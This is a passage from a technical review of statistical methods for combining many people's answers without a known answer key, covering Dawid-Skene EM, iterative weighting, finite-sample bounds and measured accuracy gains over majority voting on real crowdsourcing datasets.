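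For competences near one half, $2p-1$ is approximately proportional to the log-odds weight. At higher competences, it grows more slowly. A respondent of competence 0.9 has 5.4 times the weight of one of competence 0.6 under the log-odds rule, but only four times the weight here, and even a respondent with a perfect record has only five times the weight. Li and Yu prefer these smaller differences because estimated competences are noisy. The linear weights lose little accuracy even when the competences are exact. With one expert of competence 0.9 and four respondents of competence 0.6, they produce a tie when the expert disagrees with all four others. Settling ties with a coin toss gives 89.5% accuracy, against 90% for the log-odds rule. In the ten-item example, the linear weights also change item ten to yes, by 1.6 to 1.2.

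Li and Yu could not analyse the full iteration, but they proved a bound for a single round of reweighting. Suppose $n$ respondents follow the one-coin model and all of them answer all $N$ items. Let $\bar p$ be their average competence and $s^2$ the average of $(p_j-\tfrac12)^2$. The expected share of wrong verdicts is then at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{8nN^2s^4(1-\eta)^2}{n^2N+(n+N)^2}\right),\qquad \eta=2\exp\left(-\frac{2n^2(\bar p-\frac12-\frac1n)^2}{n-1}\right),$$

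provided that

$$\bar p\ \ge\ \frac12+\frac1n+\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)\ln 2}{2n^2}}.$$

This condition makes the majority reliable enough to serve as a provisional answer key. Small groups find it hard to meet, because average competence must be at least 0.94 with five respondents, compared with 0.76 with eleven and 0.64 with 31.

The bound falls as a fixed crowd answers more items, because each respondent's score becomes more precise. If the number of items is fixed instead, adding respondents lowers the bound until there are about $\sqrt N$ of them, and then raises it. Li and Yu attribute the rise to noise accumulating in the estimated weights.

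The bound is very weak. For 1,000 items and 31 respondents whose competences average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it only limits the error rate to at most 87%, while plain majority vote would be wrong on about 1% of items. The theorem describes what helps the method, but does not show that reweighting beats majority vote.

Simulations show more clearly how the method compares with similar ones. Li and Yu simulated 31 workers who each answered about 30% of the items, with three possible answers per item. Their linear method, EM, and a version of their method with log-odds weights were almost equally accurate on tables of 1,000 to 11,000 items, and the linear method needed the fewest rounds. In further simulations, the linear method's accuracy approached that of a rule with known competences as the crowd's average competence increased. All the simulated workers had constant competence,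 as these methods assume.

### Voting records

Baharad and colleagues came to the same problem from the theory of voting. A central bank's committee or a court may leave a long record of votes but no record of which decisions were correct. Baharad and colleagues object that Grofman and Feld's scores are usually inconsistent, because weights based on the scores can overturn the verdicts used to calculate them. They look instead for a *skill-evaluation equilibrium*, a set of competences that can be used to calculate verdict probabilities and then recovered exactly from those probabilities. The procedure for finding one is EM for the one-coin model. Baharad, Goldberger and Koppel (2011) study its convergence in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*.

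Their worked example has five voters and ten issues, and the correct answer is always yes. The majority gets only six right. The table shows the estimates from that point on. Its middle column comes from applying the two EM steps once more to the published votes.

| Voter | True competence | Agreement with majority | After one EM round | At equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
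| 2 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Voter 5 said yes every time and was always right, but the majority's mistakes make this voter look worse than voters 1 and 2. Reweighting by these first scores leaves all ten verdicts unchanged, so Li and Yu's method and the hard version of Dawid-Skene would both stop here with six right answers. EM continues because it also uses the probabilities. Three of the four wrong verdicts have a 39% probability of yes, so EM gives voter 5 partial credit for them. Those three verdicts change to yes after one round and the fourth changes after another, making all ten correct.

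The result of an example this small depends on luck, but simulations show how much iteration usually adds. In the previous section's large groups, with competences spread evenly from 0 to 1, Grofman and Feld's single pass over 100 past issues gained about 21 percentage points over majority vote, and the full procedure added about four more. With ten past issues, the gains were 12 and three points. Most of the improvement came from the first round of scoring voters against the majority, even though the majority was wrong on three issues in ten.

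### What must hold for the method to work

Two respondents are too few to estimate how reliable each one is, because they give only one agreement rate for two unknown competences. Three are enough only if none of them guesses. If respondent C guesses, A and B each agree with C 50% of the time, so the answers don't show which of the two is more competent.

Errors must also be independent once the correct answer is fixed. Suppose A and B have competence 0.8 but B copies A, while C has competence 0.7 and works alone. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 62% of items. The calculation at the start of this section then gives A and B a competence of 1 and C a competence of 0.62. These estimates are wrong because copying inflates the agreement between A and B, and more items would make them more precise without correcting them.

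Respondents must also share enough items. In the collection of 800 text pairs described in the background section, the average person answered 49. If the assignments were random, two people would have only about three pairs in common, far too few to estimate their agreement rate. EM can still work there because it compares each person with all the others who answered the same items. But if a crowd splits into two groups with no items in common, the answers provide no link between one group's scores and the other's. According to *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, identifying people's competences without an answer key is even harder when those competences vary with features of the item.

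Even when all this holds, every solution has a mirror image. Replacing each competence $p_j$ by $1-p_j$ and each $q_i$ by $1-q_i$ swaps the two terms in the brackets of the likelihood, so their sum stays the same. In the ten-item example, the mirror solution gives A and B a competence of 1/12 and C, D and E a competence of 5/12. It reverses all ten verdicts but fits the table exactly as well. Starting from majority vote normally leads to the sensible solution, provided the majority is usually right. Pullin and colleagues' prior of 60% correct answers also favours the sensible solution.

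These safeguards can fail when a crowd is barely better than chance. Baharad and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of such crowds, each with 500 voters and 100 issues. EM maximised likelihood very well, finding competences with a higher likelihood than the true ones in 99.1% of the runs. Yet most of its errors came from runs where it settled on the mirror solution and got every issue wrong. An operator who knew the correct answers to a few issues could have spotted the reversal.

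### Variants in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now apply these methods to *LLM judges*, language models that grade the output of other models. Ahn (2026) notes that most groups of such judges still combine their grades by averaging or majority vote. *AGORA*, Ahn's paper, uses EM to estimate how well each judge distinguishes good items from bad ones, and takes account of the order of the grades. On a five-point scale, its model needs five parameters per judge, compared with 20 for Dawid and Skene's full table. For yes-or-no verdicts, both models need two.

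The original method is also still used. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits it to judges' yes-or-no verdicts and uses the resulting probabilities to rank items by risk of error. It picks whichever of the two mirror solutions agrees better with majority vote. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for labelling business texts, uses majority vote as its baseline and offers Dawid-Skene for cases where raters differ in reliability. Its "raters" can be different prompts given to the same model, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) drops the independence assumption and models the dependence between judges. Li describes another method, CARE, that estimates judges' biases and correlations without an answer key.

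General statistical software has mostly moved towards using prior beliefs about competence. The user's guide for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, recommends weak priors that favour correct answers, and notes that flat priors with optimisation reproduce Dawid and Skene's EM result. Pullin and colleagues also offer a hierarchical version, which shares information between respondents, so that someone with few answers gets an estimate closer to the group's average. Cleanlab's *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators*, a software tutorial, starts from majority vote and then trains a classifier on the items. The classifier's predictions add evidence beyond the table of answers, but because it learns from the majority's verdicts, it can repeat their mistakes.

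## Measured gains in human crowds

The methods in the previous section assume that each person's accuracy is constant and that errors are independent. Neither assumption holds exactly in real crowds, so only experiments can show how much these methods improve accuracy in practice.

### Crowd IQ

In *Crowd IQ*, Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012) pooled the answers that 138 British people aged 15 to 17 gave in 2006 to an intelligence test, Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices. Each of the test's 60 visual puzzles shows a pattern with one piece missing and offers eight candidates for it. Majority voting here therefore means taking the most common of eight answers, rather than choosing between yes and no. Participants solved 36 puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5.

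The learned aggregator used no answer key. It modeled participant $j$ as knowing the answer to any puzzle with probability $g_j$ and otherwise picking one of the eight options at random. Participant $j$ is then right with probability $g_j+(1-g_j)/8$, so the average score of 60% corresponds to knowing 54% of the answers and guessing another 6% correctly. The aggregator started with every value of $g_j$ equally probable, estimated each participant's $g_j$ from the whole table of answers, and chose the most probable answer to each puzzle.

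Under this model, a vote has weight $\ln(1+8g/(1-g))$, which is 2.76 for someone one standard deviation above the average score and 1.98 for someone one standard deviation below it. Most weights therefore differ by a factor of less than 1.5, so a minority can rarely outvote a larger group.

For each crowd size, Bachrach and colleagues drew 300 random crowds and averaged their scores. With majority voting, the score rose to an IQ of about 115 at 14 members, roughly one standard deviation above the population average, and then levelled off. The learned aggregator consistently scored higher than majority voting in the whole sample. In crowds drawn from people of similar ability, it scored higher only among the 48 participants with IQs of 95 to 105. Majority voting scored higher in the groups with IQs of 80 to 90 and 110 to 120, which had 39 members each. The researchers suggest that these two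 groups had no outstanding members to whom the aggregator could give more weight, but they point out that this doesn't explain its success in the middle group.

They show the sizes of these leads only in graphs, where the curves look smooth despite a good deal of uncertainty. Averaging over 300 crowds reduces the effect of who is in each crowd, but every crowd faced the same 60 puzzles. Judging by the two standard deviations, one puzzle corresponds to about 2.6 IQ points. The larger crowds also overlap, since any two crowds of 30 from a group of 39 share at least 21 members. Bachrach and colleagues concluded that the learned model was neither significantly nor consistently better than majority voting. They proposed letting some wrong answers be more popular than others, which a later section discusses. Another section describes a neural aggregator tested on the same kind of puzzle.

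With eight options, two people who guess agree only one time in eight, rather than half the time as with two, so agreement is better evidence of knowledge and reliability is easier to learn. But wrong votes scatter over seven options, which makes the most common answer more accurate even before votes are weighted. The result therefore does not apply directly to yes-or-no questions.

### Nineteen datasets

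Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, compared majority voting with nine existing methods and one of their own on 19 sets of real crowd answers. Ten sets contain yes-or-no items, and the rest contain items with three to ten options. The table gives each method's mean accuracy over all 19 sets. The error tables come from Dawid and Skene's general model.

| Method | What it estimates | Mean accuracy | Gain in points | One-sided p-value |
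|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian weighted average, first setting | One weight per person | 83.5% | +1.6 | 0.021 |
| iBCC | Error table per person | 83.5% | +1.6 | 0.072 |
| Bayesian weighted average, second setting | One weight per person | 83.4% | +1.5 | 0.019 |
| LFC | Error table per person | 83.4% | +1.4 | 0.148 |
| CATD | One weight per person | 83.3% | +1.4 | 0.058 |
| Dawid-Skene | Error table per person | 83.1% | +1.1 | 0.167 |
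| GLAD | Ability per person, difficulty per item | 83.1% | +1.1 | 0.027 |
| ZenCrowd | One accuracy per person | 82.9% | +1.0 | 0.175 |
| CBCC | Error tables, similar within groups of people | 82.9% | +1.0 | 0.167 |
| Majority vote | Nothing | 82.0% | | |
| Minimax | Answer probabilities per person and item | 81.4% | −0.6 | 0.287 |
| CRH | One weight per person | 80.5% | −1.4 | 0.436 |

Two of the nine existing methods averaged below majority voting. These averages do not support the claim in Li and colleagues' abstract that most methods do worse than majority voting. The best methods gained 1.6 points over majority voting, removing about one in twelve of its errors.

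The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between two methods and tests whether the larger differences mostly favour one of them. Li and colleagues stress that only their own method passed at the 0.025 level. But the table contains eleven such tests, and correcting for that number would require a p-value below about 0.005, which no method reached. The 19 datasets also overlap, since one combines two others and several share items. Li and colleagues also chose their settings after seeing how different settings affected accuracy on these same datasets, although the choice made little difference within a broad range.

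Their method, the *Bayesian weighted average*, treats answers as numbers. Write $y_{ij}=1$ if respondent $j$ says yes to item $i$ and 0 if $j$ says no. The method gives each item a score $z_i$ and each respondent a weight $v_j$, and alternates between

$$z_i=\frac{\mu+\sum_j v_j\,y_{ij}}{1+\sum_j v_j}\qquad\text{and}\qquad v_j=\frac{a+n_j}{b+\sum_i (z_i-y_{ij})^2}.$$

The two sums in the first formula cover the people who answered item $i$, and the sum in the second covers the $n_j$ items that $j$ answered. The verdict is yes when $z_i$ exceeds one half. The term $\mu$, the average of all the scores, acts as one extra respondent with a weight of 1 and mainly breaks ties. The weight $v_j$ is one divided by $j$'s error rate, which is estimated as if $j$ had already answered $a$ other items and got $b$ wrong.

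These imaginary answers prevent a short lucky record from dominating. With $a=15$ and $b=4.5$, a newcomer starts with a weight of 3.3. Three answers that match settled verdicts raise it only to 4.0, while 300 raise it to 70. As a person's record grows, their weight approaches $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is their competence. This limit is 10 at competence 0.9, 2.5 at competence 0.6 and 2 for a guesser, whose weight under the log-odds rule would be zero. Since $b$ is never larger than $a$, no weight can drop below 1, so the method never reverses anyone's answers. Li and colleagues accept this restriction because crowdsourcing platforms usually filter out people who are wrong more often than right.

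They attribute the small margins to redundancy and worker quality. They argue that earlier research concentrated on datasets with three or fewer answers per item, or with many careless or hostile workers, where learned weights have much to correct. Firms now typically collect five or more answers per item from screened workers, and majority voting already does well there.

### The yes-or-no datasets one by one

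Li and colleagues show accuracy on individual datasets only in a graph. *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the figures for 20 datasets, including the same ten yes-or-no sets and an eleventh, Smile. The table shows majority voting's accuracy on these eleven and the gains over it from three methods: Dawid-Skene, Li and Yu's iterative weighted majority voting, and EBCC, a later method by Li, Rubinstein and Cohn that also learns correlations between workers.

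| What people judged | Answers per item | Items scored | Majority | Dawid-Skene | Iterative weighting | EBCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two product descriptions match | 3.0 | 8,315 | 89.7% | +4.0 | +3.1 | +3.8 |
| Quality of retrieved documents | 4.6 | 2,275 | 65.2% | +5.3 | −6.1 | +5.2 |
| Web links, first crowd | 5.2 | 2,040 | 74.0% | +2.1 | +0.9 | +3.2 |
| Web links, second crowd | 5.5 | 2,040 | 86.1% | −4.0 | +1.0 | +5.2 |
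| Film reviews | 5.6 | 4,999 | 88.5% | +3.0 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| Web links, both crowds | 10.0 | 2,040 | 83.1% | −3.8 | +0.4 | +3.3 |
| Whether one text follows from another | 10.0 | 800 | 89.8% | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.4 |
| Smile | 14.2 | 159 | 72.0% | +2.8 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Film reviews, new answers | 20.0 | 500 | 94.3% | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets about companies | 20.0 | 1,000 | 93.4% | +2.6 | +1.4 | +2.7 |
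| Whether a photograph shows a duck | 39.0 | 108 | 75.9% | +12.0 | −3.7 | +10.2 |

Dawid-Skene and iterative weighting each beat majority voting on nine of the eleven sets, and EBCC beat it on all eleven. The median gains were 2.8, 1.0 and 3.3 points, respectively. Yang and colleagues tested nine learned methods, and only one, a neural network, had a lower average than majority voting on these sets. Learned aggregation therefore looks somewhat better on yes-or-no items than on the mixed collection. Li and colleagues' explanation is that when questions have many options, error tables have too many entries to estimate from the available answers.

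Results on the film reviews support the redundancy explanation. Researchers collected a second set of answers, with 20 per review instead of five or six. Majority voting's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 94.3%, and the gain from Dawid-Skene fell from 3.0 points to 0.1. The comparison is imperfect because the second set came from different workers and covered only 500 of the reviews.

The duck photographs are an exception, with the most answers per item and also the largest gain. Dawid-Skene was right on 95 of 108 photographs and majority voting on 82. This difference would pass the sign test even if Dawid-Skene had been wrong on twelve photographs that the majority got right. Iterative weighting, which assumes one accuracy per person, did worse than majority voting. Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to workers whose accuracy depends on the correct answer. If most people overlook ducks,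 for example, asking more people doesn't help, but a method with separate accuracies for yes and no items can learn to treat a few yes votes as strong evidence.

In a small dataset, a few items can also make a gain look large. The 2.8-point gain on Smile amounts to four or five photographs. The 3.0-point gain on the 800 text pairs described in the background section amounts to a net 24 pairs, which is less likely to be luck.

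Averages over datasets also hide cases where aggregation makes a respectable gain over majority voting but is still less accurate than ignoring the crowd and giving the same answer every time. According to class frequencies that Purificato and colleagues report, 78.3% of the web-link items have the same correct answer. Always giving that answer would have been more accurate than the first crowd's majority vote (74.0%) and the best of the nine learned methods (77.3%).

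### Newer measurements

In the 2026 version of their paper, Purificato and colleagues retested several methods on four of the yes-or-no sets. The Bayesian weighted average gained 3.0 points on the film reviews, nothing on their new answers, 2.5 on the first crowd's web links and 1.4 on the product descriptions. Iterative weighting gained 1.7, 0.0, 1.0 and 2.3 points on the same sets, in that order. These results agree fairly well with the older ones and again show no gain at 20 answers per item.

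Purificato and colleagues report an accuracy of 50.2% for Dawid-Skene on the film reviews, no better than chance, whereas Yang and colleagues obtained 91.5%. Two other methods, GLAD and MACE, also scored about 50% there. Purificato and colleagues suggest that GLAD and MACE make assumptions about workers that don't fit the data. For Dawid-Skene, at least, a difference in software or data preparation seems more likely, since Yang and colleagues got good results with it on the same reviews.

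Purificato and colleagues also tested a rule that uses the true share of yes items and the crowd's average accuracy on yes and no items, but treats all workers alike. On the first crowd's web links, this rule gained 4.4 points over majority voting, more than the Bayesian weighted average did. Much of the possible gain there came from knowing which answer was more common, without knowing which workers were reliable. On the film reviews, where the two answers are equally common, the rule gained only 0.4 points, while individual weights gained 3.0.

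Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) released a much larger collection in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*, with about six million answers from 2,413 workers on a commercial platform to a million three-option tasks. A typical task asks which of three gestures differs most from the others. With about six answers per task, majority voting was right on 92.7% of the tasks. The best of ten learned methods, ZenCrowd, reached 95.3%, which is over a third fewer errors, while two of the ten were less accurate than majority voting.

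The ranking of methods did not carry over from the older datasets. EBCC, which had beaten majority voting on all eleven yes-or-no sets, scored only 91.1% here. ZenCrowd, the best method here, had gained 0.1 points on average on those eleven sets and lost 8.2 points on the retrieved documents. Choosing an aggregator because it performed best on another collection is therefore risky.

Most methods improved when Wang and colleagues applied them separately to each batch of similar tasks completed within a short period. ZenCrowd reached 96.7% this way, even though each batch contained far fewer answers to learn from. Workers' accuracy varied with the kind of task and over time, so a single competence estimate for each worker over the whole six months was too crude.

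With a million tasks, chance explains almost none of these differences. But the platform established the correct answers partly with aggregation algorithms and partly with expert supervisors, so a learned method may score well because it resembles those algorithms. The measured gains of two to four points could therefore be too high, and the data do not show by how much.

### Cropland Capture

Learned weights made almost no difference in Cropland Capture, a game in which volunteers judged whether a marked box in a satellite image contained any cropland. They cast around 4.6 million votes, in 2013 and 2014 judging by the published samples. In *Vote Aggregation Techniques in the Geo-Wiki Crowdsourcing Game*, Baklanov, Fritz and colleagues compared several methods on 854 images that an expert had labelled after the game. They ignored "maybe" votes, merged duplicate images and removed blurry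 ones.

Two of the methods, Dawid-Skene's EM and an algorithm called KOS, used only the votes. The theory behind KOS assumes a regular assignment of items to people, and the researchers also tried a normalized version of the algorithm. Their own method used the expert's labels to estimate each volunteer's accuracy $p$ and weighted that volunteer's votes by $2p-1$.

| Images included | Majority | EM | KOS | Normalized KOS | Weights from expert labels |
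|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 854 | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 90.6% |
| 729 with at least 4 votes | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 91.1% | 91.6% |
| 404 with at least 10 votes | 94.6% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 94.6% | 95.0% |

The expert-based weights lead by seven, five and two images. Even the largest lead would pass the sign test only if the weights changed no more than one of the majority's answers from right to wrong. Removing the volunteer with the most suspicious voting record increased the lead on all 854 images to 1.4 points, but after nine removals it had fallen to 0.6.

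These leads may also be overstated. Baklanov and colleagues say they used 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing, yet the percentages in the table match whole numbers of images out of 854, 729 and 404. The scoring may therefore have included the images that determined the weights. That would matter a lot because the volunteers had voted on an average of only nine of the expert's images. A volunteer with only one such vote gets a weight of 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, so their weighted vote on that image always supports the correct answer.

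Baklanov and colleagues give two reasons why all the methods performed almost equally. First, votes were spread very unevenly, so many images had too few for any rule to work with. Second, the volunteers were mostly good, and none of those with more than 12 votes on the expert's images answered at random. Some of the most active volunteers were more accurate than every aggregation method, but the methods with learned weights evidently gained little from this.

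Restricting the comparison to images with at least ten votes raised majority voting's accuracy by 4.7 points, far more than weighting did. Some of that increase may have come from those images being easier, since the number of votes per image was not assigned at random.

### Skin lesions

Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024) found a clearer benefit in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, which had a large separate set of training questions. They analysed answers from 315 users of a mobile app who sorted images of skin lesions into seven types, so this was again not a yes-or-no task. About three quarters of the images came from the training set, on which users learned the correct answer after responding. The rest came from a test set of 1,511 images without feedback, each of which received 21 to 25 answers.

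Users varied widely in skill. The average user was right on 42.7% of test images, and the middle half of users ranged from 24% to 61%. Simple voting was still right on 78.2%, compared with 74.7% for an average dermatologist. Weighting each vote by the user's training accuracy raised the crowd's accuracy to 79.6%, a gain of 1.4 points (95% interval 0.6 to 2.3, from repeated resampling of the test images).

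A gain this small is surprising in a crowd with such a wide range of skill. One reason for the small gain is that better users also answered more questions, so they already had more influence before their votes were weighted. The average user was right 42.7% of the time, but the average answer was right 58.1% of the time.

The form of the weights hardly mattered. A logarithmic rule derived from Bayes' theorem also scored 79.6% and disagreed with the simpler rule on only 0.5% of images. Giving the more active users individual error tables, which account for the lesion types each user tends to confuse, brought a gain of only 0.8 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.8. This was a smaller gain than simple weighting achieved, although the method changed more of the majority's verdicts (6.0%, compared with 3.5%).

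Hasan and colleagues also tried dropping weaker users. Following only the user with the best training record on each image gave 78.0%, about the same as the whole crowd. A plain vote among the best seven gave 80.3%, and the best combination of selection and weighting gave 80.5%, a gain of 2.3 points over the whole crowd. The researchers found these crowd sizes by comparing results on the test images, so anyone who has to choose the size beforehand should expect slightly lower accuracy. Weighting all users by training accuracy avoids having to choose a size.

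Using the answer key took up much of the users' time. Of the 143,209 answers, 107,506 were on training images, about three for every answer on a test image. These answers were also used to teach the users and determine their prizes, so weighting was not their only purpose. Raising the number of votes per test image from 8 to about 24 improved simple voting from 74.9% to 78.2%, more than twice the gain from accuracy weights.

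### Redundancy, skill and answer keys compared

None of these studies varied redundancy, the spread of skill and the use of an answer key one at a time, so differences between rows in the next table may have other causes. For the yes-or-no datasets, the table gives the range of the median gains of Dawid-Skene, iterative weighting and EBCC. The Cropland Capture figures are from before any volunteers were removed.

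| Crowd | Answers per item | Spread of skill | Answer key used for weights | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachrach and colleagues, whole sample | Varied | Standard deviation of 9 points in accuracy | No | Positive, shown only in graphs |
| Bachrach and colleagues, similar ability | Varied | IQs within 10 points | No | Positive in one group, negative in two |
| Yang and colleagues, five yes-or-no sets | 3 to 6 | Not reported | No | +1.0 to +3.8 |
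| Yang and colleagues, six yes-or-no sets | 10 to 39 | Not reported | No | +0.7 to +3.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, all tasks together | 6 | Varied by task and over time | No | −4.7 to +2.6 |
| Baklanov and colleagues, votes only | About 20 on average, very uneven | Active volunteers mostly reliable | No | −0.8 to +0.1 |
| Baklanov and colleagues, expert labels | About 20 on average, very uneven | Active volunteers mostly reliable | Yes | +0.5 to +0.8 |
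| Hasan and colleagues, accuracy weights | 21 to 25 | Middle half of users from 24% to 61% right | Yes | +1.4 |
| Hasan and colleagues, weights and selection | 21 to 25 | Middle half of users from 24% to 61% right | Yes | Up to +2.3 |

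## Why estimated weights can do worse than equal weights

When competences are known and errors are independent, log-odds weights never do worse than majority vote. Several learned aggregators in the previous section did do worse, partly because they had to estimate their weights. The correct weight for a respondent of competence 0.7 is 0.85. If that competence is estimated from ten items with known answers, the share the respondent gets right has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3/10}=0.145$. An estimate one standard error too low gives a weight of 0.22, and one that is one standard error too high gives 1.70. Two equally good respondents can easily get weights that differ by a factor of nearly eight. With 100 items, the standard error falls to 0.046, and the corresponding weights are 0.64 and 1.08.

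### Bias and variance

Equal weights are too low for the best respondents and too high for the weakest, and collecting more data doesn't change this. Statisticians call such a fixed error *bias*. Estimated weights are roughly right on average but depend on luck, and the size of these chance fluctuations is their *variance*. If $w$ is the correct weight and $\hat w$ the weight in use, the expected squared error is

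$$E\big[(\hat w-w)^2\big]=\big(E[\hat w]-w\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat w).$$

A weight's mean squared error is its squared bias plus its sampling variance. Equal weights have only squared bias. Since only the ratios between weights matter, the common weight can be set to the average of the correct ones, and the squared bias then averages $s^2$, the variance of the correct weights across respondents. The error in estimated weights is mostly sampling variance, which is approximately $1/(mp(1-p))$ for a respondent of competence $p$ with $m$ scored items.

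In the earlier group of five with competences from 0.6 to 0.8, $s^2$ is 0.12 and the second term averages about $5/m$. Estimated weights are therefore closer to the correct weights than equal weights are only if each respondent has more than about 42 scored items. In the group with one expert of competence 0.9 and four respondents of 0.6, eleven scored items each are enough.

Weights affect accuracy only when they change a verdict. Suppose three respondents get eight, seven and six of ten test items right. Add-one smoothing gives them odds of 3, 2 and 1.4. Adding log-odds weights is equivalent to multiplying odds, and $2\times 1.4=2.8$ is less than 3, so the first respondent overrules the other two. If all three have a true competence of 0.7, using these weights instead of a majority vote lowers accuracy from 78.4% to 70%. The next table shows the average over all the scores such a group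 could get, and the same average for a group with one real expert.

| Weights | Three at 0.7 | One at 0.9 and two at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct log-odds weights | 78.4% | 90.0% |
| Equal weights | 78.4% | 79.2% |
| Estimated from ten items, add-one smoothing | 71.9% | 86.6% |

Estimating weights from the same ten items lowers the first group's accuracy by 6.5 points and raises the second group's by 7.4. In the first group, the estimated weights reproduce majority vote for only 31% of the possible outcomes of the test, and for most of the others, one respondent gets enough weight to decide the answer alone. With 100 items, the first group's loss shrinks to roughly a third of a point, and the second group gets almost the entire possible gain.

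### Finite-sample guarantees

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse respondents whose errors are independent and who have each answered some past items with known answers. They point out that no rule for turning past scores into verdicts is best for every possible set of competences. In the table, for example, each rule is more accurate for only one of the two groups.

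They compare two kinds of weight. The plug-in weight is the log-odds weight with the observed share of correct answers in place of the competence. It becomes infinite after a perfect score, which a respondent of competence 0.7 gets on ten items about one time in 35. The more cautious weight is the observed share minus one half, which is proportional to Li and Yu's linear weight and can be used after a single scored item. With $n$ respondents, the probability of a wrong verdict under the cautious weights is at most

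$$\exp\left[-\frac{8}{n}\left(\sum_{j=1}^n \left(p_j-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)^2\right].$$

The cautious weight cannot exceed one half, so the formula cannot make full use of an outstanding expert. Suppose one respondent is infallible and two others have competence just above 0.75. Even with accurate estimates, the two together outweigh the infallible one, so the crowd is wrong whenever both of them are, on about one item in 16. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that this is the worst case, which would mean that the cautious formula with exact competences never loses more than 6.25 percentage points of accuracy.

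For the plug-in weights, they prove that every weight is within $\varepsilon$ of its correct value, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if each respondent has enough scored items to satisfy

$$m_j\min(p_j,1-p_j)\ \ge\ 3\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{4\varepsilon+1}-1}\right)^2\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}.$$

For five respondents of competence 0.7, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this requires about 28,600 items each. A normal approximation suggests that about 3,100 would be enough. With 28,600 items, the theorem only guarantees that fewer than 86% of verdicts are wrong, whereas plain majority vote is wrong on 16%. The guarantee shows that plug-in weights work with enough items, but it is far too loose to help decide when to start using them.

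Another of their bounds depends only on the observed scores, which a user can check. It limits the chance that misleading scores make the user trust a wrong verdict. For five respondents, lowering this limit to 5% takes 10,000 scored items per respondent. When the scores don't meet the bound's condition, the user can use the cautious weights instead. Berend and Kontorovich's *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2015) adds that this makes little difference when competences are near one half, because the two formulas then give nearly the same weights.

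Their simulations of groups of five are more useful than the bounds. In one group, with competences of about 0.50, 0.51, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.9997, the cautious weights did better than the plug-in weights until about 13 items had been scored. When the researchers instead drew competences evenly between 0 and 1, the cautious weights stayed ahead until about 60 items. Majority vote did badly in both settings, with error rates of 13.5% and 50%. Both settings favour learning, since one has an almost infallible member and the other has many members who do worse than chance, so they are weak evidence about crowds of similar, fairly competent people.

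### Stability under calibrated estimates

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*. They also assume independent errors, and they ignore respondents whose estimated competence is below 0.5. Their main assumption is that estimates are unbiased, in the sense that respondents with an estimated competence of 0.7, for example, have a true competence of 0.7 on average.

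Under that assumption, they prove that the accuracy calculated from the estimates equals the actual accuracy, on average. It follows that log-odds weights are on average at least as accurate as equal weights, because they maximise the calculated accuracy for any given estimates. Even very imprecise estimates therefore don't make weighting worse than majority vote on average, as long as they are unbiased in this sense.

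Raw scores do not satisfy the assumption. A respondent's score equals their competence on average, but respondents who get all ten items right have an average competence below 1. The losses in the table above arise in the same way. Add-one smoothing is right for a population whose competences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but all three respondents had a competence of 0.7.

Bai and colleagues also limit how far accuracy can fall below that of the correct weights. If no true competence differs from its estimate $\hat p_j$ by more than $\delta_j$, and $A$ is the accuracy calculated from the estimates, the average loss is at most

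$$\frac{1-A}{2}\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{\delta_j}{1-\hat p_j}.$$

There is also a slightly tighter version of the bound. For five respondents whose competences are each estimated at 0.7, with errors of at most 0.05, it allows a loss of 5.8 points. The real loss is at most 0.7 points, reached when two respondents have competence 0.75 and the other three have 0.65. So this bound is also loose, but here it overstates the possible loss.

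Small errors in the weights often leave accuracy unchanged, because a verdict changes only when an error is large enough to change which of two opposing groups has more weight. In Bai and colleagues' running example, four respondents have competences of 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6, and the correct weights give 84.5% accuracy. Estimating the best respondent's competence at 0.68 instead of 0.8 changes no verdict. Estimating it at 0.92 lets that respondent overrule the other three, and accuracy falls to 80%. Based on simulations of this kind, the researchers suggest that overestimating competence usually does more harm than underestimating it. There are exceptions, such as estimating the best respondent's competence at 0.5, the level of a guesser, which lowers accuracy in this example to 76.5%.

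### Learning weights from an answer key

Wang and Michoel (2019), in *Accurate wisdom of the crowd from unsupervised dimension reduction*, tested how many known answers a learned rule needs before it beats methods that use none. One of their two datasets contains 24 dermatologists' yes-or-no decisions on whether to treat or biopsy 111 skin lesions. The other contains eight teams' confidence scores for whether a particular protein regulates each of 200 genes. The researchers trained eight standard classifiers, including logistic regression and random forests, on the correct answers to between 10% and 90% of the questions, using 200 random splits at each percentage. The competing methods used everyone's responses to all the questions but none of the correct answers. One of the most accurate, principal component analysis, computes the single score per question that best accounts for the pattern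 of responses.

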